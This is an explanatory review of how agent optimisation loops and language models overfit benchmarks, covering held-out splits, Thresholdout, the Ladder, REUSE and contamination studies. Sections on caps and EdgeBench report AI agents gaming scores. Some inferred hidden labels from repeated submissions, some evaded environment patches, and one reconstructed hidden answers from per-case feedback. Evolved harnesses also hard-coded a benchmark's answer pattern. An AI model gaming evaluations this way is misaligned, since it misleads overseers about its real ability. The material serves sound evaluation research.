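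On those 34 tasks, the evolved harnesses were no better than the original. Averaged over two runs, the pass rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4, and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average over the three models was 63.2% before and after. Extending the search from five rounds to ten did not help Claude Opus 4.6, which ended at 63.0%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method appears prone to severe overfitting. That would require the harnesses to have improved a good deal on the 45 search tasks, but the researchers report no score for those tasks. The closest available figure is from a separate experiment in which they searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, and the average pass rate rose 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. If the gain on the 45 tasks was similar, the harnesses had very little improvement that could fail to carry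 over to other tasks.

The final test was also too small to detect such a gain. Each model made 68 attempts (34 tasks, two runs), so its pass rate has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points if the attempts are independent. GPT-5.4 mini's fall of 1.4 points is equivalent to one attempt out of 68.

The edits also do not give clear evidence of overfitting. During harness evolution, the agent mostly added general advice, such as producing some output early and copying fragile files before changing them. The researchers did find memorised details, including exact commands and facts about particular datasets, but these came mostly from a different procedure that adapts the harness to one task at a time.

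A simpler explanation is that the search found little to improve. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may not depend much on the harness, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the harness made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its whole harness during play and 43.3 with a fixed one.

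The comparison with repeated attempts weakens claims of progress on Terminal-Bench more. When no unit tests were available to guide the search, making five attempts and letting the model pick the best raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while harness evolution with a similar budget gave 67.4%.

A second experiment did find a prompt full of task-specific text. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, took 22 hard tasks from the previous edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and had three optimisers improve the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. Each optimiser had 200 attempts and saw only 12 of the tasks. The researchers then scored the resulting agents on all 22 tasks, with two attempts at each. They mostly report percentages for the 12 tasks and for all 22, but subtracting the passes on the 12 from the passes on all 22 gives the result on the 10 unseen tasks.

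| Agent | Passes on the 12 optimised tasks (of 24) | Passes on the 10 new tasks (of 20) | Passes on all 22 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 |

The subtraction assumes that the same attempts on the first 12 tasks count towards both totals. It gives the same 65% that the researchers report for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks.

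GEPA rewrites an agent's prompt after reflecting on records of its attempts. Its agent passed two more attempts than the original on the tasks GEPA could see and three fewer on the others. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the numbers are too small to establish a loss, and across all 22 tasks GEPA's agent passed only one fewer of its 44 attempts than the original. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting because it grew from 5 lines to 103, and the new text consisted of lessons filed under the names of individual tasks. Meta-Harness instead made a general repair to how the agent detects finished commands and handles malformed tool calls, and its agent did best on the new tasks.

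RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, credit this rule for the optimiser's strong transfer to unseen tasks. But its lead over Meta-Harness at this stage comes entirely from the 12 tasks used for optimisation. In a second round, all three optimisers worked on all 22 tasks. GEPA's agent then passed 32 attempts instead of 24, but no unused tasks remained to test how much of that gain would carry over to unseen tasks.

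### Shortcuts that pass a held-out test

A held-out split detects a gain that depends on particular tasks. It can't detect a shortcut that works on every task in the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to separate these shortcuts from real improvement by examining the evolved harness itself. If S is the score on the search tasks, they divide the gain from the original harness to the evolved one into three parts:

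Overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, with shortcuts disabled)

Extra computation = S(original, with the same computing budget as evolved) − S(original)

Remainder = total gain − overfitting − extra computation

An analysis agent searches the harness for shortcuts, such as stored answers or rules that match particular phrases, and disables each with the smallest change it can find. To measure the effect of extra computation, it gives the original harness as many model calls as the evolved one uses, for example by taking a majority vote over ten answers. A human reviewer checks both steps. Because the agent may miss some shortcuts, the overfitting figure is a lower bound, and the remaining gain is an upper bound on real improvement.

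Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser. The gain on the search tasks was statistically significant in 21 of them. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, but the results differed widely between the four benchmarks. The table gives the mean for each benchmark, calculated from the individual results and rounded.

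| Benchmark | Type of task | Significant results | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | household chores in a text simulation | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | multiple-choice mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | producing many varied answers | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The high overall figure therefore comes from two benchmarks with exploitable patterns. In LiveMath, many questions include an option stating that one of the other answers is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. Of the 35 search questions, 21 contained this option, and it was the right answer every time. All three optimisers found the pattern. One wrote code that selects the option without calling the language model, and the other two put the rule into written instructions.

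A held-out test could not expose the trick because the test questions had the same flaw. The option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was correct every time. With one evolved harness, a very small model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Its overall test score was about 60%, which would look respectable for research-level mathematics.

On ALFWorld, two evolved harnesses stopped using a language model. One had become a 503-line program with a table of likely locations for each object and a fixed sequence of steps for each chore. Ding and colleagues had deliberately kept several types of chore out of the search set, but the evolved harnesses still scored nearly perfectly on the test set. They suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the edits, had learned about this well-known benchmark in training. The program gives this some support, because it contains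 a rule for taking things to the fridge even though none of the search tasks involved cooling an object. But a model could also write such a rule from common sense, and the researchers did not test which explanation was right.

Ding and colleagues use the word overfitting to cover more than adaptive overfitting. Gains from adaptive overfitting disappear on fresh tasks from the same source, but this program's true performance on new ALFWorld games is high. Because the games are a narrow source, success on them is only weak evidence of an agent's ability to plan in an unfamiliar house. It is also debatable whether every rule of this kind is a fault, since a person who knows that microwaves heat food would use that knowledge too.

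The results on SWE-bench Verified show the opposite weakness. With two of the models, the evolved harnesses solved 8.3 and 12.5 percentage points more of the 48 search tasks than the original harness did. The analysis found no shortcuts or extra computation, so it assigned the whole gain to the remainder. On the 50 test tasks, both evolved harnesses did worse than the original. When a harness does better on the search tasks by luck, an auditor has no shortcut to disable, so only tasks that were not used in the search can reveal the problem.

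Choosing the harness by its score on separate validation tasks, rather than by its search score, helped somewhat. It raised the average test score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, with 24 validation tasks, but by only 0.8 points on LiveMath. The test score rose in 10 of the 16 combinations where the researchers tried this method and fell in the other 6.

### What separates harmless reuse from harmful reuse

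The number of tasks explains much of the difference between the reassuring and the worrying results. At a pass rate of 65%, a score has a standard error of 0.7 points on 5,000 independent tasks and 7 points on 45. If a loop picks the best of ten equally good harnesses whose errors have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's score will be about 0.5 points too high on 5,000 tasks and 5.5 points too high on 45. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the inflation also shrank as the selection set grew. A small benchmark may not support even ten comparisons between similar harnesses, while a large one can support hundreds between methods that differ by several points.

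Overfitting also depends on what feedback the agent sees. An agent that sees only scores can overfit only by keeping changes that scored well by chance, which is slow when the test set is large. An agent that can read the tasks and answers can train on them or store them in a table, and a large test set then does little to prevent overfitting. Zhao and colleagues' C compiler failed in this way, although nobody had told the agent to cheat. Detailed records of failures fall between these two cases, because a loop can turn them into named lessons, as GEPA did.

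Reusing a benchmark is also safer when the candidates are similar and only large score differences affect later choices, as in much human research. The risk grows when someone tries many variants and reports only one. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many variants were tried and how correlated their errors were.

None of these conditions helps when the whole benchmark has the same flaw. A thousand more LiveMath questions of the same kind would make the score more precise, but it would still be misleading. To find out whether a harness has learned any mathematics, an evaluator needs questions from another source, or at least a separate score for the questions without an option that gives away the answer.

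## Limiting what each test reveals

A development loop can overfit to a hidden test set only to the extent that test results reveal information about it. An organiser can therefore limit overfitting by returning a yes or no instead of a score, returning a score only when something unusual happens, or allowing fewer tests. Each restriction also takes away feedback that honest developers could use, but the protection it provides can be calculated.

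### Counting what the loop could have learned

Suppose an agent submits models to a validation set of 5,000 items, and after each submission it learns only whether the new model beat the previous best. Call the list of answers so far the transcript. The agent's next model depends on its training data, its random choices and the transcript. If the first two are fixed, each possible transcript leads to exactly one model. In principle, someone could write down all of these models before looking at the validation set. The bound for candidates fixed in advance therefore applies to all of them, including the model the agent ends up with.

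With N possible transcripts, n items and an accepted risk of error δ, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound becomes

ε = √(ln(2N / δ) / 2n)

This is called a description-length bound, because ln N is proportional to the number of bits needed to describe a transcript. In Dwork and colleagues' version, if a statistical check fails with probability β for a model fixed in advance, it fails with probability at most 2ᵏ × β for a model chosen after k bits of feedback. Each extra bit can double the risk, but the risk shrinks exponentially as the test set grows, so the number of items has to grow only in proportion to the number of bits.

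Bertran and colleagues apply the bound to their one-bit feedback, with limits of 50 queries and 7 improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing for it to beat. To identify the model that set the j-th record, it is enough to know which of the other 49 queries produced the remaining j − 1 records. For the first record there is one possibility, and for the seventh there are

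49! / (6! × 43!) ≈ 14 million

They share a 5% risk of error equally among the seven records, which gives

ε₁ = √(ln(2 × 1 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

ε₇ = √(ln(2 × 14,000,000 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000) ≈ 4.7 percentage points

With at least 95% confidence, every record-setting model's score is within its margin. Accounting for fourteen million possibilities only doubles the margin. The bound holds whatever the agent's objective, because even an agent trying to overfit has only these transcripts to work with.

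A sharper calculation for accuracies well above 50% reduces the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets in the experiments. These margins were narrow enough to distinguish the best models from earlier ones, so the researchers could certify that the agent had made real progress.

The same formula shows how much other kinds of feedback could reveal. The table applies it to 5,000 pass-or-fail items at 95% confidence.

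| Feedback to the loop | Possible transcripts | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.9 |
| 50 one-bit answers, model at the seventh improvement | 14 million | 4.7 |
| 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers | 2⁵⁰ | 6.2 |
| 10 exact scores | 5,001¹⁰ | 9.4 |
| 50 exact scores | 5,001⁵⁰ | 20.7 |

Counting submissions is a poor way to measure leakage, because ten exact scores come with a weaker guarantee than fifty yes-or-no answers. The margins are upper limits, and an actual attack may gain less. For example, a majority-vote attack with 50 random lists would gain about 3.2 points on 5,000 balanced items, roughly half of the 6.2 points that the bound allows for 50 bits.

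Some descriptions that look short are too long to give a useful guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a model rebuilt from a 32-token prompt is nearly 20 points on 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it gives every string of tokens equal weight, whereas their prompts use a compact technical shorthand. Their prompt experiments provide good evidence that the winning strategies were simple, but don't certify the scores as the one-bit experiments do.

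All of these bounds require that the organiser set the limits on queries and improvements before the run, and that the feedback be the agent's only source of information about the test set. If the test items were in a language model's training data, the number of possible transcripts no longer measures how much information the model has about them.

### Thresholdout

Developers usually have a training or development set that they can study freely, and its scores are often close to the truth. Thresholdout, a method that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the holdout mainly to catch the cases where they aren't. An analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm does the following:

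1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout average with fresh noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

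The analyst receives a number from the holdout only when the training score is misleading. Suppose the threshold is 4 points, ignoring noise. If a model scores 78% on the training set and 76.5% on the holdout, the analyst is told 78% and learns only that the holdout score is within 4 points of that. A model that has memorised its training data might score 95% on the training set and 77% on the holdout. The analyst is then told about 77%, and the budget falls by one.

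The noise makes the method differentially private, which means that replacing any one item in the data changes the probability of any given output by no more than a small factor. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a database, but it also limits overfitting, because an analyst can't tailor a model to particular holdout items if the answers hardly depend on any one of them.

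Dwork and colleagues prove a guarantee for m questions, a budget of B, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. With a threshold of 3τ/4 and suitable noise, every answer is within τ of the true average until the analyst has used up the budget, provided that the size of the holdout is at least a constant times

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β) / τ))}

The required holdout size grows with only the logarithm of the total number of questions, but with roughly the square root of the budget, which is the number of questions allowed about results that overfit the training set. A holdout of n items can therefore support a number of questions exponential in n, as long as no more than about n² of them concern such results. This is consistent with the hardness results, which limit the total to about n² adaptive questions, because here the analyst can already answer most of the questions correctly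 from a second dataset, the training set.

This reduces precision. With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout cannot confirm an improvement of 1 point, and halving the tolerance requires about four times as many holdout items. The budget also runs out quickly if training scores are usually misleading, as with a large neural network that gets nearly every training example right. The theorem still holds if any second dataset replaces the training set, so using a separate development set would help in that case.

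In a simulation of this effect, an analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a random label that none of the variables predict. She picks the variables most strongly correlated with the label, keeps those whose correlation has the same sign on the holdout, and builds a classifier from them. With 500 variables, the classifier's accuracy measured on an ordinary holdout exceeds 63%, although its true accuracy is 50%. When she checks the holdout only through Thresholdout, she does not overfit it, and the reported accuracy stays within the expected tolerance. The simulation used Gaussian noise instead of the Laplace noise in the theorem, so it illustrates the method but does not test the exact guarantee.

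Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which lets the analyst ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a model's accuracy falls below a given level. It limits the number of questions and the number of yes answers. If a yes means that a result failed the check, and failures are rare, few sequences of answers are possible, so the description-length bound applies. The analyst has to choose questions for which a yes is unlikely, or the limit on yes answers will end the session early.

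### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard only has to show how good the best submission is, so it doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder around this narrower goal. The organiser chooses a step size. If a submission beats the published score by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old score.

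With a step of 1 point and a published score of 80%, a submission that scores 80.7% does not change the published score. One that scores 81.6% raises it to 82%, and the next change requires a score above 83%.

This removes most of the information a majority-vote attacker needs. On 10,000 balanced items, the score of a random list of answers has a standard error of half a percentage point. If the leaderboard shows 50%, only about one random list in 44 scores above 51% and changes the displayed score. After that, a list has to score above 52%, which happens about once in 32,000 attempts. Nearly all of the attacker's submissions therefore leave the displayed score unchanged and reveal very little about the labels.

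Blum and Hardt's proof counts transcripts. If the step size is η, the published score can improve only about 1/η times. Anyone who knows when each improvement happened and what score the board then showed can reconstruct everything the entrant saw. For k submissions, that takes at most about

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits

A smaller step η makes the published score more precise but allows more transcripts. The error is the gap between the published score and the true performance of the best submission so far. With the best choice of η, it is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while ordinary leaderboards can have errors that grow with √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if all submissions are fixed in advance.

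The Ladder's worst-case bound is weak on test sets of ordinary size. For 10,000 items and 400 submissions, the proof gives a margin of about 16 points at 95% confidence, more than the 6.4 points that a majority-vote attack gains from exact scores. The advantage is that the margin grows slowly with the number of submissions. It is about 19 points for a million submissions, whereas a million exact scores would be enough to reveal every label. Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder did much better than its bound in practice. Under their attack, its scores were only slightly biased. On submissions from a Kaggle competition where little overfitting had occurred, its ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own.

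The drawback for honest entrants is that they can't see small improvements. Several can add up to a visible one, because each submission is compared with the published score, but the entrant can't tell which changes helped. The choice of step size also matters, so Blum and Hardt offer a version with no setting to tune, which releases a score only if the improvement is statistically significant. An organiser can run one Ladder per team, which works only if nobody enters under several names, or one per place on the leaderboard.

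### REUSE and the error budget for a whole run

The Ladder protects the published score, but a self-improving agent must also decide which changes to keep, and later changes build on any mistakes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE that aims to make all of these decisions correctly. With at least 95% probability, every change it accepts during a run raises true performance.

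In each round, a proposer, which may be a language model, offers up to K modified versions of the current system. REUSE compares them with the current system on the same test set every round and reports only which version it accepted, if any. The proposer can use the development data without limit, but it receives no test scores and no list of the tasks that a version failed.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the comparison is a paired sign test. REUSE ignores the tasks on which both systems pass or both fail. Suppose the two systems differ on M tasks, and the new version passes W of them while the old one fails. If the new version were no better, each of the M tasks would be at best a fair coin toss for it. The p-value is therefore the probability of getting at least W heads in M tosses:

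p = Pr(Binomial(M, 1/2) ≥ W)

If the two systems differ on 100 tasks and the new version wins 65 of them, p is about 0.0018. An ordinary test at the 5% level would accept the new version. REUSE may still reject it, because it has to account for all the other comparisons the run could have led to.

The number of these depends on the decision history. If p changes have been accepted in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which this happened, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each acceptance could have been of any of K versions, so there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ histories in all. Each history leads to its own current system and its own K new versions. Sun and colleagues divide the total error allowance α among all of these comparisons, and each one receives

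δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

Here p is the number of earlier acceptances, not the p-value. The first two factors in the denominator spread the allowance over rounds and over numbers of acceptances, so the total stays below α however long the run lasts. Half of each share goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. REUSE adds this bound to a running certificate of total progress.

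With α = 5% and K = 8, the sign test in the first round has an allowance of about 0.0008. If the systems differ on 100 tasks, the new version must win at least 67 of them to be accepted. By round 11, after two acceptances, there are 2,880 possible histories, and the new version must win at least 80. On a test set of 2,000 tasks, 67 and 80 wins correspond to measured gains of 1.7 and 3.0 points. Early improvements are therefore much easier to get accepted than late ones.

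Some of this growing strictness is unavoidable, because even accept-or-reject decisions without scores reveal something about the test set. Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of acceptance rules that compare a test statistic with a threshold. Their hypothetical proposer adds a useless feature to each real improvement and notes which versions the rule accepts. The useless features in those versions tend to be ones that happen to suit the test set. The proposer then combines these features into a version with no true gain. If the threshold rises too slowly with the number of acceptances, the rule will almost certainly accept this version when the run is long and the test set is large. The proof uses scores that can take many values, so it leaves open whether the result holds for pass-or-fail tasks.

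### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Covertype, a public dataset that describes patches of forest by elevation, slope, soil and similar measurements. The task was to tell one type of tree cover from the other six. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine learning pipeline. It had 50,000 training and 20,000 development examples to work with. The test set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the researchers estimated true performance on another 50,000 that were withheld from every method. They counted an accepted change as false if it did not improve performance on those 50,000. They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds.

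The table compares REUSE with three other acceptance rules. Best-of-K accepts the version with the largest positive gain on the test set. The second rule tests every version at the 5% significance level. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% equally among the 1,600 versions a run could test.

| Rule | True gain, 2,000 examples | Accepted per run | False, all 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 examples | Accepted per run | False, all 30 runs |
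|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| 5% test for each version | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With 2,000 test examples, almost a fifth of the changes that best-of-K accepted were false, but its final systems were as good as those from REUSE. The false changes were mostly small, and the search evidently made up for them. On this task, REUSE gave the researchers better reason to trust each step but did not improve the final system. That trust could matter more where a harmful change is hard to undo, or where someone has to justify each change to an auditor.

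The comparison with Bonferroni is less impressive than it looks, because the two methods differ in more than their statistics. Only REUSE screened its candidates before testing them. The proposer built up a draft on the 20,000 development examples, and REUSE sent it to the test set only when its gain on those examples was statistically convincing. In ten further runs with 2,000 test examples, REUSE used the test set only about four times per run. If it tests one candidate at a time, its first sign test has an allowance of 0.6%, compared with 0.003% for each of Bonferroni's 1,600 tests.

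Sun and colleagues also ran a version that skipped this screening and tested one candidate on the test set in every round. It made no false acceptances, but with 2,000 examples it accepted only 30 changes across 30 runs. Much of the progress in the main experiment therefore depended on a development set ten times the size of the smaller test set. A Bonferroni rule with the same screening would be a fairer comparison.

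Another experiment isolates the effect of the final test. The researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening so that poor candidates would pass it. In ten runs with 10,000 test examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no true improvement and accepted 47 that did. When the researchers removed the test and accepted every candidate, six changes that brought no true improvement got in, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. The final systems were again about equally good.

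The experiments don't establish the 5% error rate, because thirty runs without a false acceptance are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% per run. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof. Bonferroni had no false acceptances either, although its proof doesn't cover adaptive proposals, so the results can't show that REUSE's extra allowance for decision histories was needed here. The estimates of true performance contain error even with 50,000 examples, so some of the 75 changes counted as false may have been tiny improvements. This matters less for REUSE, whose smallest accepted gain with 2,000 test examples was 1.2 points.

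The certificate of total progress is valid but very conservative. In the ten further runs, it guaranteed an average gain of 0.74 points, while the estimated gain was 6.38 points.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for language-model agents. Sun and colleagues used a single tabular task, where tests are easy to run and examples are plentiful, and they name coding agents as a next step. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench, the first change would have to fix at least eight tasks without breaking any, a gain of 9 points. If it passed and REUSE immediately tested another candidate, that candidate would have to fix at least eleven more. Few changes to a harness fix that many tasks, so REUSE would usually report that the benchmark is too small to tell whether a change helps.

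### Caps on submissions

The simplest restriction is a cap on how often anyone can submit. According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle relies mainly on such a cap and to some extent on reporting scores with fewer digits. A cap is easy to explain and enforce, but two projects with AI agents suggest that it has to be very low if each result is informative.

Anthropic tested automated research on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share findings. The agents were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor (0) and a strong model trained on correct labels (1). Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing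 methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work.

The researchers had removed all the labels from the agents' sandboxes. An agent could submit predictions to a remote server as often as it liked, and received only a score each time. This turned the test set into a selection set, as Wen and colleagues recognise. Some agents trained many versions that differed only by chance, kept the one that scored highest and built on it. Others used changes in their scores to infer some of the hidden labels. Elsewhere the agents found shortcuts in the data unrelated to the research problem. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new ways around their patches to the environment.

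Wen and colleagues report that a cap suppressed the gaming only when it was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and kept gaming. The report doesn't give rates of gaming at different caps, so ten is only a rough guide. Even ten submissions would leave some selection error.

A score of 0.97 on a test set that the agents could query without limit is therefore hard to interpret. Data that played no part in the search gives better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and coding datasets, adjusting only their settings. The idea with the highest score worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a larger production model, the score rose by half a point, which was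 within the noise. They recommend using entirely new datasets to test ideas that agents discover.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, is a benchmark that can return more detailed feedback. It has 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, games and other areas, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. The agent works in one container, an isolated software environment, while a separate judge container holds the hidden tests. The agent can submit its work repeatedly and receives whatever feedback the task allows.

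While developing the benchmark, the researchers looked for agents that raised their scores without doing the intended work. In a task about predicting fluid flow, the judge reported the error on each hidden case. Over more than 400 submissions, one agent used these reports to recover the hidden answers, although no label ever left the judge's container in readable form. It scored a perfect 1.000 without solving the physics, while the best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165. Feedback on individual cases reveals far more per submission than a single overall score, so a cap on submissions would have to be even tighter here to have the same effect.

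Other agents benefited from luck. In a dungeon game with random levels, one agent made 311 submissions, which averaged 484, but its best scored 1,501. In a simulated walking task, the judge at first used the same random conditions every time. One agent scored 301.5 under those conditions but averaged only about 12 over 100 episodes it ran itself. More varied hidden conditions help in the walking task, because the agent can no longer tune its work to one case, but they don't fully solve the problem in the dungeon game if the benchmark counts only the best submission.

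The ByteDance researchers responded by revising or dropping the affected tasks. They made feedback coarser where it could reveal hidden answers, set submission budgets and waiting times, and tested variable behaviour under several sets of hidden conditions. They also cut off network access where an agent might look up a solution. They describe the incidents as findings from development, not results of the finished benchmark, and caution that the safeguards do not stop every adaptive attack. They don't report how well each safeguard works by itself.

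*EdgeBench* also scores snapshots of the agent's work at regular intervals and keeps those results from the agent. The snapshots show how the work develops between submissions, but they are scored by the same hidden judge that provides the feedback. The published learning curves track the best score so far under that judge, so they can include gains from luck and from fitting the hidden tests. The organisers would need a second set of hidden tests, whose results never reach the agent, to separate those gains from learning that carries over to new cases.

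## Test questions in the training data

Limits on feedback can't protect a test that is already in a language model's training data. A single web page in that data can contain all the hidden answers, far more than the few bits of information about them that one score provides.

### How test items reach a model

Test questions enter training data most directly through web crawls. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, takes its problems from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many AI developers train on the same projects. A crawler can therefore collect the bug report, the human-written fix and the release notes without downloading the benchmark's own files.

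A developer who deletes every exact copy of a test from the training data may still leave other versions of it there. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and text generated by another model. Model-generated text is hard to screen. If a developer uses a strong model that has memorised a benchmark to write practice questions for a weaker model, some of those questions may be close copies that a search for the original wording will not find.

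*Silicon Bureaucracy* argues for these routes without measuring them, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of test questions. It found that such copies were widespread, although the Olmo team had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased and translated test items got past text-matching filters and still led to overfitting.

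Test items can also enter the training data later, in post-training, when developers teach a model to answer questions well. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a test question paired with a worked answer from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers to the question and receives a reward when the final answer is right, so the training text need not include the published solution.

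### Memorising an item and practising the format

Suppose a benchmark tests whether models can pick the culprit in murder mysteries from a list of suspects. A model that has memorised the culprit in one story gains a point on that story only, but a model trained on hundreds of similar stories might learn how their authors tend to plant clues, which would improve its score on stories it has never seen.

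Memorising test questions biases the score. Practice with the format can raise true performance on such stories, as the evolved rules did on ALFWorld, but the higher score is weak evidence of a broader skill, such as reasoning about long documents.

*Soft Contamination* measured this kind of practice. Models fine-tuned on a realistic number of reworded test items also improved on other items from the same benchmark. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, training on reworded items raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. The paper calls this shallow generalization. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the gain extended to HumanEval, another such set, so the models had learned something useful beyond the benchmark they practiced on.

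*Soft Contamination* recommends publishing a score on a control benchmark from the same field next to each target score, since a held-out split of MuSR would not have revealed the problem. A large gain on only the target benchmark suggests that the model has had practice with that benchmark's format.

A model may memorise a test item without its score changing. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that distinguish memorisation, where the model has stored the item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. Contaminated models sometimes memorised items without exploiting them. Researchers therefore have to measure the score itself to find out how many points contamination adds.

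### What a known amount of exposure does to a score

An early approach was to write a new version of an old test. GSM1k (2024) is a set of new school-mathematics problems that researchers commissioned to match the widely used GSM8K. According to Braun, the two sets match in the proportion of people who solved each problem, the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. A model that does much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K was probably trained on the old problems, or close copies of them.

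As with the rebuilt ImageNet test set, any difference in difficulty that remains between the old and new problems after matching distorts the gap in scores. Practice on school mathematics in the same style would raise both scores, so a small gap doesn't rule out such practice. The gap also can't show how often a model was trained on the old problems, because the researchers had no control over its training. In experiments in 2026, researchers set the amount of exposure themselves.

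Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The training data combined ordinary web text with between zero and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Models trained on one to ten copies scored close to those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly 100%.

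When Schaeffer and colleagues then changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, the contaminated models fell back to the level of clean ones. The clean models solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems, so they were far too weak to have learned competition mathematics from a few thousand examples. The experiment shows that small models can reach a near-perfect score by recitation alone. A large model that can already solve some of the problems might gain more from seeing them.

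The test copies also made up a large share of the training text. One copy of the test contains about 1.4 million tokens. The largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training text, compared with a fifth for the smallest model. In a training run of 14 trillion tokens, they would be one part in 100,000. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models for longer on fresh text, the test copies had less effect, which suggests that their share of the training text matters as well as their number.

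Signs of memorization appeared well before the score changed. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the published solutions, token by token. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated the best result that unlimited training on clean data could achieve, and almost every model trained on even one copy did better. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates to infinity from five small models. But it fits the general pattern that a few exposures to a text help a model predict it but aren't enough for the model to reproduce it.

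Part of the reason is that longer answers are harder to reproduce from memory. If a model has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it completes a memorised solution of 100 tokens about 37% of the time and one of 400 tokens less than 2% of the time. Randomness in the output makes recall even less reliable. For models that had seen 1,000 copies, raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40. Multiple-choice tests offer less protection, because a model only has to remember which option was right.

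Singh measured how much exposure to the answers affects larger models' scores. He generated 2,048 new tasks in Python and SQL, a database language. Each task shows a code and four possible values, and the correct value is recorded only in a private list. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it gets 25% right. For each combination of model and language, Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. He trained one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that was trained on its answer and a score from one that wasn't.

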